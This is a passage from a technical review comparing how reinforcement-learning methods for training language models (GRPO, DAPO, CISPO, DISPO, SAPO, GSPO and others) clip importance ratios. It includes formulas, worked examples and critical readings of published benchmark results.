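Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with a context of about 8,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, two versions with RPG-Style Clip finished at 48.3% and 50.7%, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. But RPG also differs from these baselines in its KL penalty. Further tests varied the strength of the penalty and the clip range but not $c$, so we cannot tell how much the ceiling contributed.

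When a paper compares a new rule with "GRPO" or "DAPO", the baseline may already include dual clipping. In the PPO code shown in *ASPO Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization*, which uses functions from the open-source training library verl, the parameter `clip_ratio_c` sets a ceiling for every token with a negative advantage. Published formulas don't always include this ceiling. *UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective for DAPO without one, but its appendix includes one in an analysis of the same method.

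### Bounding all four cases

Liu and Chen's method, ABC-GRPO, removes the gradient of any token whose ratio is outside the clip range, whether its advantage is positive or negative. It clips the ratio before multiplying it by the advantage and drops the outer minimum of the PPO objective. Keeping that minimum would undo the change, because it would select the unclipped term when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high.

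With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, ABC-GRPO treats negative advantages exactly as dual clipping with $c=1.2$ would. It also stops raising the probability of tokens in good responses if their ratios have fallen below 0.8. If a token's probability has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 in a correct response, that response therefore does nothing to raise it, although ASPO boosts this kind of token.

Liu and Chen trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with four updates per batch and varied the limits separately. The table gives average results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 64 answers per problem. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and Pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. A dash marks a figure they did not report.

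| Ceiling (negative advantage) | Floor (positive advantage) | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | None | 34.5 | 59.4 | 0.036 |
| 3 (dual clipping) | None | 34.5 | 61.7 | 0.032 |
| 1.2 | None | 37.7 | 67.2 | – |
| None | 0.8 | 32.6 | 61.9 | – |
| 1.2 (ABC-GRPO) | 0.8 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 0.39 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 33.7 | – | 0.045 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 30.6 | – | 0.776 |

The first three rows differ only in the second clip. Setting it to the usual value of 3 did not change accuracy and raised Pass@64 by about two problems out of 100. Setting it to 1.2 raised accuracy by 3.2 points and Pass@64 by 7.8, or seven problems, six of them from AIME 2024. Full ABC-GRPO did slightly better. It also beat DAPO, which scored 36.5 in accuracy and 69.5 in Pass@64, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

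Liu and Chen attribute GRPO's loss of entropy to a few extreme tokens. Only 0.215% of ratios exceeded 1.2, but the highest reached about 40. The dual-clipping run contradicts this explanation. Its ceiling of 3 removed the gradients of those extreme tokens, but entropy still fell to 0.032. The benefit of lowering the ceiling to 1.2 must therefore come mostly from tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 3.

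The drift that Shao and colleagues found under random rewards may explain why those tokens matter. It pushes the probabilities of high-ratio tokens, many of them rare, back down, which lowers entropy. A ceiling of 3 leaves this push in place for ratios between 1.2 and 3, while a ceiling of 1.2 removes it. ABC-GRPO also removes the opposite push below the range, so it should cause no drift under random rewards. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, since entropy fell when some high-ratio tokens in bad responses kept their gradient and rose when some low-ratio tokens in good responses kept theirs. But Liu and Chen did not test the explanation directly.

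Their runs with ceilings of 1.3 and 3 were no more accurate than GRPO without a ceiling, which suggests they are wrong to conclude that having a finite ceiling matters more than its value. Tightening all the limits from 0.2 to 0.1 made training fail before it finished. A ceiling of 1.2 may happen to suit this set-up, or results may vary a lot between runs, which the experiments can't rule out because they used a single random seed. The evidence for the second clip is therefore thin, with no clear benefit at the usual setting and a promising result at a much stricter one for a single small model.

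### Removing the bound for good responses

Unbounded Positive Asymmetric Optimization (UP), from Fan and colleagues at ByteDance and Michigan State University, keeps the limits for bad responses but removes them for good ones. Simply deleting the upper bound would let weights grow with the ratio. UP avoids this by dividing the current probability by itself, with a stop-gradient on the denominator:

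$$\tilde r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)},\qquad \nabla\tilde r_t=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The value of $\tilde r_t$ is always 1, so every token in a good response has a weight of 1. In the running example's correct response, the fourth token gets a weight of 1, compared with 0 under token clipping and 3.00 without clipping. Fan and colleagues describe this as equivalent to the basic policy gradient, but the old policy generated the responses, and UP no longer corrects for the difference between the old and current policies.

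The table compares the weights outside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, with $c=3$ for dual clipping and UP.

| Advantage | Ratio | Token clipping | Dual clipping | ABC-GRPO | UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | $r_t$ | $r_t$ | 0 | 1 |
| Negative | Above 3 | $r_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.2 to 3 | $r_t$ | $r_t$ | 0 | $r_t$ |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

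On Qwen3-14B-Base, UP raised DAPO's peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from 47.7% to 51.2%, with higher entropy and a similar gradient norm. A version of UP for GSPO raised the peak score of a 30-billion-parameter MoE model from 52.7% to 55.7%. With GRPO, UP raised a vision-language model's accuracy on geometry problems from 59.3% to 62.6%. In a comparison of twelve methods on Qwen3-8B, UP with GRPO had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks, at 61.3%, followed by GSPO at 60.2%. GRPO alone averaged 55.8%.

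Two further runs on the 14-billion-parameter model tested parts of the design. In the first, Fan and colleagues kept the ordinary ratio for good responses but removed its upper bound. Training was stable for about 80 steps before the gradient norm rose to around $10^{13}$. Large ratios can destabilize training, at least in good responses, where each update increases the ratio further.

In the second run, Fan and colleagues removed the ratio and all clipping from both good and bad responses. Training became unstable within 25 steps, so some limit on bad responses was necessary, though not necessarily the second clip. The instability more likely came from removing the lower bound, which normally stops training from pushing down tokens that have already lost much of their probability. The second clip only caps the ratio, and with the ratio gone, no token could have a weight of 8 or 40 for it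 to correct.

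## What happens when the weight is clipped but the gradient is kept?

Weight clipping limits a token's influence on an update without dropping the token. MiniMax introduced it as CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling) after finding that token clipping kept rare words such as "Wait" from contributing to the gradient. CISPO differs from PPO only in the gradient, and Xu (2025) remarks that the change can look like a mere renaming because both methods clip the same ratio.

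### Clipping a constant

CISPO builds on REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with each token weighted by its importance ratio. It maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\Big],\qquad \hat r_{i,t}=\mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes the gradient computation treat the clipped ratio as a constant. The fraction in front divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. GRPO instead averages within each response first.

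PPO's objective depends on the parameters only through the ratio. In the running example, the fourth token of the correct response has a ratio of 3.00. Clipping replaces this ratio with the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient.

In CISPO, the parameters also enter through $\log\pi_\theta$. The stop-gradient blocks the path through the ratio and leaves the path through the log-probability open:

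$$\nabla J_t=\hat r_t\,A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

Clipping now replaces one constant weight with another. With an upper bound of 1.2, the fourth token's weight would drop from 3.00 to 1.2 rather than to 0. Inside the clip range, the gradient is $r_tA_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the same as in PPO.

The rule would fail without the stop-gradient. Differentiating $r_t\log\pi_\theta$ as a product gives $r_t(1+\log\pi_\theta)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The fourth token's current probability is 0.03, whose logarithm is about −3.5, so the factor in brackets would be about −2.5 and the update would lower the probability of a token in a correct response. The update would have the wrong sign for every token with a probability below about 0.37.

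Swift's *Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO)*, a page of documentation for an open-source training framework, implements the rule in a few lines of code. The code computes the ratio, caps it, detaches it from the gradient, and multiplies it by the advantage and the log-probability. With a cap of 5, the running example gives these weights:

| Token | Ratio (advantage +1) | Weight | Ratio (advantage −1) | Weight |
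|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |

The cap has no effect on the correct response, where the fourth token again accounts for half of the total weight. In the wrong response, the fourth token's share falls from about 73% to 62.5%. Dual clipping with $c=3$ would have removed that token's gradient.

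### Truncated importance sampling

Statisticians capped importance weights long before language models used them. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, studied how to estimate the average of a quantity $h$ under a distribution $f$ from $n$ samples of another distribution $g$. The ordinary estimate weights each sample by $w=f/g$. If $g$ rarely produces values that are common under $f$, a few huge weights can dominate the estimate, and its variance may even be infinite. Ionides replaced $w$ with $\min(w,\tau)$, which introduces a bias:

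$$\text{bias}=\int_{f>\tau g}h(x)\,\big(\tau g(x)-f(x)\big)\,dx$$

Truncation introduces bias but keeps the variance at or below $\tau\,\mathbb{E}_f[h^2]/n$. Ionides shows that, for a broad class of problems, it lowers the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

For CISPO, $g$ is the old policy, $f$ is the current one, and $h$ is the advantage times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. In 10,000 draws, the old policy would produce the fourth token of the wrong response about 100 times and the current policy about 800 times. Capping the weight at 5 makes the 100 occurrences count as 500, so the estimate misses 300 of the 800. In the bias formula, this shortfall is $5\times0.01-0.08=-0.03$. The token's contribution to the average squared weight, which drives the variance, falls from $0.01\times8^2=0.64$ to $0.01\times5^2=0.25$.

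Capping the weight $w$ leaves $h$, the quantity being averaged, unchanged. Ionides prefers this to capping the product $hw$, because extreme values of $h$ can contribute a large part of the true average. CISPO likewise caps the ratio but not the size of the token's gradient.

*Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) fits a distribution $q$ by averaging $\nabla\log q$ over samples, each with a truncated weight. Multiplying each term by an advantage gives an update of the same form as CISPO's. The paper describes the same trade-off, in which truncation lowers variance but adds some bias.

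Ionides recommends $\tau=\sqrt n$ as a general choice. This cap grows with the sample size, so the bias disappears as data accumulate. The cap would be 1,000 for a batch of a million tokens and 5 for a batch of only 25. CISPO uses a fixed cap, so its bias remains however large the batch is. The square-root rule does not transfer directly to training, because it assumes independent samples and the tokens of a response depend on one another. It minimises only the error of a single estimate, whereas a trainer must also avoid steps large enough to damage the policy.

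### MiniMax's test

MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B-base with CISPO, GRPO and DAPO on the mathematics problems from the DAPO project. On AIME 2024, CISPO scored higher than the other two after the same number of steps and matched DAPO's score in half the steps.

CISPO also used DAPO's filtering of uninformative prompts and its penalty for overlong responses, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the clipping rule better than the comparison with GRPO. MiniMax's original diagnosis came from a model with an unusual mix of attention mechanisms, so it might not have applied to other models, but CISPO also learned faster on Qwen2.5-32B, which has ordinary attention. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and MiniMax reports no repeated runs.

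MiniMax set $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ so high that the weight had no lower bound, and tuned only $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, whose value it did not publish. In its report on the later M2 models, MiniMax (2026) clips the ratio to between 0 and $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, which is the same rule because a ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative. The upper bound prevents excessively large updates, and the lower bound of zero lets the weight shrink when a token becomes improbable under the current policy.

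A positive lower bound would greatly increase the downward push on tokens in wrong responses that have already become much less likely. Suppose the probability of a token in a wrong response has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005. Its ratio is 0.01, so CISPO without a lower bound gives it a weight of 0.01. A lower bound of 0.8 would raise the weight to 0.8, and the token would get eighty times the downward push.

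*From log π to π* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to CISPO in general form. The paper defines CISPO with a positive lower bound of $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ on the weight. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, a weight held at 0.8 on the gradient of the log-probability is a weight of $0.8/\pi$ on the gradient of the probability, which grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches zero. The objection doesn't apply to the version MiniMax used, which has no positive lower bound. The corresponding weight there is $r/\pi=1/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which stays constant as the token's probability falls.

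Their own method, Decoupled Gradient Policy Optimization (DGPO), changes the weights only in the two cases where token clipping sets them to zero. For a low ratio in a bad response, the weight is $r\,(r/(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}))^n$, which shrinks faster than the ratio. For a high ratio in a good response, it is $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})^{1/m}\,r^{1-1/m}$. The integers $n$ and $m$ control how fast these weights change with the ratio. With $m=2$ and an upper bound of 1.2, the fourth token of the correct response gets a weight of about 1.90. The fourth token of the wrong response keeps its full weight of 8.00, so DGPO does not address the problem dual clipping was designed to solve.

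### Different caps under one name

The same number can produce different caps because there are two conventions for writing the upper bound. NVIDIA's *CISPO*, which documents the NeMo RL training library, follows MiniMax's notation and adds the upper setting to 1. Lower and upper settings of 1.0 and 5.0 allow weights from 0 to 6. Swift uses its setting directly as the maximum, so 5.0 means a cap of 5. It takes that number from ScaleRL, a large study by Meta that adopted CISPO. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which trains language models to bargain, also uses 5.0 as the cap itself.

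Some researchers use very different bounds for CISPO as a baseline. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) sets both $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.2. Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *DISPO*, set them to 1 and 100. The weight of the fourth token in the running example depends heavily on the choice:

| Allowed weights | Correct response (ratio 3.00) | Wrong response (ratio 8.00) |
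|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0 to 5 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 to 6 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 to 101 | 3.00 | 8.00 |

With the narrowest clipping range, all tokens get almost equal weight, whatever their ratios. The widest range has the same effect as ordinary importance sampling unless a ratio exceeds 101. Results for CISPO are therefore hard to interpret if the clipping bounds aren't reported.

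### Tokens that keep moving

The cap limits the size of each update to a token's probability, but not how far that probability can move overall. Token clipping would stop raising the probability of the correct response's fourth token once it reached 0.012, but CISPO keeps raising it.

The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to the token's weight times one minus its probability. With the weight capped at 5, this product rises from 0.99 at the old probability of 0.01 to 2.91 at 0.03 and 4.75 at 0.05, then falls to 2.50 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 0.9. If training makes enough updates on the same batch, the policy can therefore become nearly certain of the token before the gradient becomes small.

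If the weight has no lower bound, it shrinks along with the token's probability in bad responses. CISPO is therefore better at preventing a token's probability from falling to near zero than at preventing it from rising to near one.

Raising the cap reduces the understatement of large ratios but strengthens the continued push in good responses, and lowering it does the opposite. No single cap can remove both biases, so several methods add another control.

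### MiniMax's optional mask

MiniMax proposed one such control, a mask on each token's term in the CISPO objective. The mask multiplies the term by 0 in the two cases where token clipping drops the token, and by 1 otherwise. The mask and the weight have separate bounds. With a mask range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a weight cap of 5, the fourth token gets a weight of 0 in the correct response and 5.00 in the wrong one. The masked objective is token clipping with a cap on the weights that would otherwise be unlimited. Unlike dual clipping, it still lowers the probability of the tokens whose probability has risen most in bad responses.

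One compromise is a wider mask. If it drops tokens only above a ratio of 4, the fourth token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.04 before the correct response stops raising it. MiniMax presented the mask as a general formulation that covers several clipping rules but trained M1 without it, so its report does not show which range works best. Karaman and colleagues cite reports of sudden collapse under CISPO as a reason for more control.

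### Separate bounds for correct and incorrect responses

DISPO (Decoupled Importance Sampling-weighted Policy Optimization) keeps CISPO's objective but uses separate lower and upper bounds on the weight for correct and incorrect responses. Karaman and colleagues allow weights from 0.8 to 11 in correct responses and from 0 to 101 in incorrect ones. The fourth token in the running example therefore gets 3.00 and 8.00, the same as without clipping.

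They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with 16 updates per batch and responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The table shows the models' accuracy on AIME 2024 and their mean over five benchmarks, calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Test | DAPO | CISPO | DISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mean of five | 56.6 | 57.9 | 60.2 |
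| Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | 50.2 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mean of five | 62.8 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (MoE) | AIME 2024 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (MoE) | Mean of five | 59.0 | 61.3 | 63.7 |

The ranking is the same for all three models. However, Karaman and colleagues selected each run's checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, which inflates the results on that benchmark. Their method's 5.6-point lead over CISPO there, on the 14-billion-parameter model, is fewer than two of the 30 problems. The means over five benchmarks are better evidence, although the experiments cover only mathematics and don't measure variation between runs.

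The CISPO baseline used bounds of 0 and 101 for all responses. DISPO therefore treats incorrect responses the same way as CISPO and differs only on correct ones, where it raises weights below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers weights above 11 to 11. Ratios above 11 are probably much rarer than ratios below 0.8, so the gain more likely comes from the lower bound.

If the probability of a token in a correct response has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, the token's weight is one ninth under CISPO and 0.8 under DISPO. Entropy rose during training with DISPO and fell with CISPO, as we would expect if DISPO restores probability to tokens that were becoming less likely. But no run changes only the lower bound, so this explanation is untested.

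Karaman and colleagues tested each bound separately on the 14-billion-parameter model. To test the bounds for correct responses, they started with every weight fixed at 1 and no training on incorrect responses. To test the bounds for incorrect responses, they started with full DISPO and tightened one bound.

| Responses used | Weights under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 1 | Slow, steady improvement, constant entropy |
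| Correct only | 1 to 1.28 | Faster improvement, slowly rising entropy, later decline in accuracy |
| Correct only | 1 to 11 | Faster improvement, quickly rising entropy, lower peak than with 1.28 |
| Correct only | 0.8 to 1 | Modest gain in speed, slowly falling entropy |
| Correct only | 0 to 1 | Modest gain in speed, slightly lower peak than with 0.8 |
| Both | 0 to 1 in incorrect responses | Sudden collapse into repetition |
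| Both | 1 to 101 in incorrect responses | Response length falling towards zero |

In correct responses, weights above 1 raised entropy and weights below 1 lowered it. Allowing both gave higher accuracy than allowing either alone. The final version of DISPO uses an upper bound of 11, although 1.28 reached a higher peak in the isolated test. Karaman and colleagues acknowledge that finding good values takes trial and error.

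The collapse into repetition shows the risk of weakening the penalty when a token in a bad response has become more probable. The token's gradient is already small if its probability is close to 1, and capping the weight at 1 reduces the gradient further, so the policy fails to unlearn its mistakes. The shrinking responses show the opposite problem, in which a lower bound of 1 on the weight keeps pushing down tokens that are already improbable. Fu and colleagues predicted this kind of instability.

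The result on repetition seems to conflict with Liu and Chen's experiments, in which ABC-GRPO improved accuracy even though it removes the penalty from every token with a ratio above 1.2. The explanation may be that ABC-GRPO also stops reinforcing tokens above that ratio in good responses. In DISPO's failed run, correct responses could still raise a token's probability with a weight of 11, while incorrect ones could lower it with a weight of at most 1. The balance between rewards and penalties may therefore matter more than the cap on the penalty alone.

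Karaman and colleagues, who presented DISPO at the 2026 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, also report that CISPO collapsed suddenly with any $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ below 100 or $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ below 1. This is hard to reconcile with ScaleRL, which used a much lower cap of 5. Their paper is also inconsistent about the threshold, since its discussion of repetition attributes the failure to an $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ below 1, which would be a cap below 2. One training set-up is not enough evidence to conclude that CISPO needs a cap near 100.

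### A weight that fades with distance

Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) replaces the fixed cap with a smooth function that reduces a token's weight as its ratio moves far from 1. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, developed it in Alibaba's Qwen team. SAPO maximises $f(r_t)A_t$, averaged over tokens and responses as in GRPO, with the gate function

$$f(r)=\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(r-1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

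The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly it levels off. SAPO needs no stop-gradient, because the parameters enter through the ratio and the gate never becomes completely flat. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f(r_t)\,A_t=r_t\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\Big(\frac{\tau}{2}(r_t-1)\Big)\,A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

The squared hyperbolic secant, $\mathrm{sech}^2$, is 1 at a ratio of 1 and falls as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. Gao and colleagues plot this factor as the gradient weight, but the full weight on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ also includes the ratio. The table gives the full weights for a token in a good response, with $\tau=1$ for SAPO and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 for token clipping.

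| Ratio | Token clipping | CISPO, cap of 5 | DISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 0.03 |

SAPO's weight peaks at about 1.57 when the ratio is near 2, then falls. The fourth token of the correct response gets a weight of 1.26, compared with 0 under token clipping and 3.00 under CISPO. A rare token's probability can therefore keep rising past the PPO bound, but the updates weaken long before the policy becomes certain of the token. At low ratios, SAPO hardly differs from ordinary importance sampling. A ratio cannot be more than 1 below the centre, so the gate's factor never drops below about 0.79 on that side.

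Gao and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones, so weights shrink slightly faster in bad responses. They argue that lowering one token's logit raises the logits of the hundreds of thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary. Few of these are suitable at any given point, so penalties can introduce more noise than rewards do. In the wrong response of the running example, the fourth token's weight falls from 8.00 to about 0.02.

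SAPO thus shares dual clipping's weakness of almost removing the penalty on the tokens whose probability rose most in bad responses. DISPO's collapse into repetition suggests this could be dangerous. But SAPO also withdraws the reward from such tokens in good responses, which may keep penalty and reward in balance.

Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, after some initial fine-tuning. They trained it on mathematics problems with four updates per batch and compared SAPO with GSPO and with GRPO plus routing replay, which reuses recorded expert choices. Both baselines collapsed early. SAPO remained stable for longer without routing replay and reached higher accuracy on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BeyondAIME, a set of harder competition-style problems. Gao and colleagues report these results as training curves and note that all the methods may eventually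 become unstable.

The team also used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL vision-language models on mixed mathematics, coding, logic and visual tasks. SAPO again beat both baselines for the same compute, this time on the 30-billion-parameter version with two updates per batch. Neither comparison included CISPO, so they do not show whether fading weights work better than a fixed cap.

In the temperature experiment, training was most stable with a negative temperature of 1.05, less stable with 1.0, and markedly unstable with 0.95. This effect is surprisingly strong, because moving from 0.95 to 1.05 lowers the weight of a token with a ratio of 3 only from about 1.36 to 1.17 and barely affects tokens with ratios near 1. Small differences can accumulate over thousands of updates, but without repeated runs, random variation is also a plausible explanation.

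*ARLArena* (2026), which compares methods for training agents over many turns, argues that SAPO still works token by token and so does not explicitly prevent a few extreme tokens from destabilising a whole response. Tokens with ratios around 2 are the more plausible cause, because SAPO gives them the largest weights. Tokens with very high ratios are an unlikely cause, since they get almost no weight. In *ARLArena*'s experiments, clipping whole responses was a key factor in stable training.

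Gao and colleagues argue that SAPO behaves much like a rule for whole responses when the token ratios are close together. They approximate its average gate over a response by a single gate applied to the geometric mean of the ratios. When the ratios are also near 1, the error is at most about $\tau^2/4$ times the variance of their logarithms. In more than 100,000 responses, this variance was usually below 0.02, which limits the error to about 0.005 at $\tau=1$. In the correct response of the running example, the variance is about 0.23 because of the fourth token. The choice between separate ratios and one shared ratio has the greatest effect in responses like this, where a few tokens are outliers.

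## What happens when a whole response shares one ratio?

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one importance ratio for a whole response and applies it to every token. Zheng and colleagues developed the method at Alibaba and used it to train the Qwen3 models. Because all tokens share the ratio, an outlier token cannot receive a huge weight on its own, and when clipping removes the gradient, it does so for the whole response.

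### Matching the ratio to the reward

The argument for GSPO over token ratios is that importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, but GRPO usually has only one sample of the next token for each prefix. Zheng and colleagues argue that a ratio based on one sample cannot correct the distribution and instead adds noise to the gradient. They say this noise accumulates over long responses and that clipping makes it worse. Their argument is open to question, since the noise in single ratios may average out over a batch.

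They also argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward. GRPO scores a response as a whole but corrects each token separately. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with two responses that begin with the same words, a correct one with an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one with an advantage of −0.5. The shared tokens have the same ratios in both responses, so the two updates to those tokens cancel.

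But suppose the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the correct response and half as likely to write the wrong one. The opening now leads to success more often, so training should make it more probable. Weighting each response by its full ratio does this, because the net weight on the opening is $0.5\times2-0.5\times0.5=0.75$.

### The geometric mean of the token ratios

The full ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios, and it can become enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. GSPO takes the root that matches the length of the response, which gives the geometric mean:

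$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log r_{i,t}\Big)$$

The sequence ratio of those 1,000 tokens is 1.01. Zheng and colleagues take the root to reduce variance and to let responses of different lengths share one clip range. Taking the root also removes most of the correction in Mao and colleagues' example. If both responses are 4,000 tokens long, their sequence ratios are about 1.0002 and 0.9998, and the net weight on the opening falls from 0.75 to about 0.0002.

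GSPO puts the sequence ratio into PPO's clipped objective and averages over the $G$ responses in a group:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

The four cases of token clipping now apply to whole responses. GSPO drops a good response if its sequence ratio is above the range and a bad one if it is below. Otherwise, the gradient for a response is

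$$s_iA_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Every token in the response has the same weight, $s_i$, whatever its own ratio. Zheng and colleagues set $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.0003 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.0004, so weights inside the clip range differ from 1 by at most 0.0004. GSPO therefore works mainly as a filter, and a response that passes it gets almost the same update as under the basic policy gradient.

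### Separate advantages for each token

A shared ratio does not require a shared advantage. In a conversation or a task with several turns, a trainer may want to reward one turn more than another. Zheng and colleagues provide a variant called GSPO-token, which gives each token the ratio

$$s_{i,t}=\mathrm{sg}(s_i)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\big)}$$

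The fraction always equals 1, as in UP, so $s_{i,t}$ has the same value as $s_i$. The gradient of $s_{i,t}$ involves only the token's own log-probability, so the trainer can multiply it by a separate advantage $A_{i,t}$ for each token. If all the advantages in a response are equal, GSPO-token has the same objective value, clipping condition and gradient as GSPO.

If tokens in the same response have advantages of different signs, GSPO-token can keep the gradient from some of them. When the sequence ratio is too high, only the tokens with a negative advantage keep their gradient.

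### The running example at different lengths

In the correct response of the running example, the token ratios are 1.00, 1.05, 0.95 and 3.00. Their product is about 2.99, and its fourth root is about 1.315, far above GSPO's limit of 1.0004, so all four tokens lose their gradient, including the three whose probabilities have barely changed.

A longer response dilutes the same outlier. If one token in a response of $L$ tokens triples in probability and the others stay the same, the sequence ratio is $3^{1/L}$:

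| Length in tokens | Sequence ratio | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3161 | Dropped |
| 100 | 1.0110 | Dropped |
| 1,000 | 1.0011 | Dropped |
| 2,700 | 1.00041 | Dropped |
| 2,800 | 1.00039 | Kept |
| 10,000 | 1.00011 | Kept |

One unusual token removes the whole gradient from a good response shorter than about 2,750 tokens, but in a longer response that token gets the same weight as all the others.

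Like token clipping, GSPO does not cap high ratios for bad responses. In the running example, the wrong response has token ratios of 1.00, 1.05, 0.95 and 8.00, which give a sequence ratio of about 1.68. All four tokens get this weight, so the fourth token's share of the total falls from about 73% to 25%. In a response of 4,000 tokens, a single ratio of 8.00 would raise the shared weight only from 1 to about 1.0005. A ceiling like dual clipping's would therefore rarely matter, except in very short responses.

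### More clipping and faster learning

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, and adjusting the clip ranges did not close that gap. GSPO still learned faster. They conclude that GRPO's token-level gradient estimates are noisy and use samples inefficiently.

A range this narrow should produce a large gap. Mao and colleagues measured the logarithm of the full ratio in 217,454 responses and found a standard deviation of about $0.0304\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by $L$ gives the standard deviation of GSPO's log-ratio, which is about 0.0005 for a response of 4,000 tokens. GSPO's upper limit of 0.0004 is less than one standard deviation from zero, so many responses cross it, and clipping a response clips all its tokens.

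The finding shows that a method can discard many tokens and still learn quickly. It is weaker evidence that token gradients are mostly noise, because GSPO and GRPO also weight the remaining tokens differently. A run that dropped whole responses but gave the remaining tokens their own ratios would help separate the effect of discarding tokens from the effect of weighting, but Zheng and colleagues do not report one.

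In *SSPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed the reverse pattern, with GRPO clipping the largest share of tokens and GSPO clipping almost none. They do not state GSPO's clip range. A range of 0.8 to 1.2, borrowed from GRPO, would explain the result, because for a 3,000-token response its upper limit would be more than 300 of Mao and colleagues' standard deviations away. GSPO would then have run with practically no clipping, which could also explain the abrupt drops in reward late in its training.

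### Tokens lost and tokens hidden

GSPO's clipping can discard useful tokens. A correct solution may contain thousands of tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed, but large increases in the probabilities of a few others can remove the whole response from the update, whereas token-level clipping would have removed only those few.

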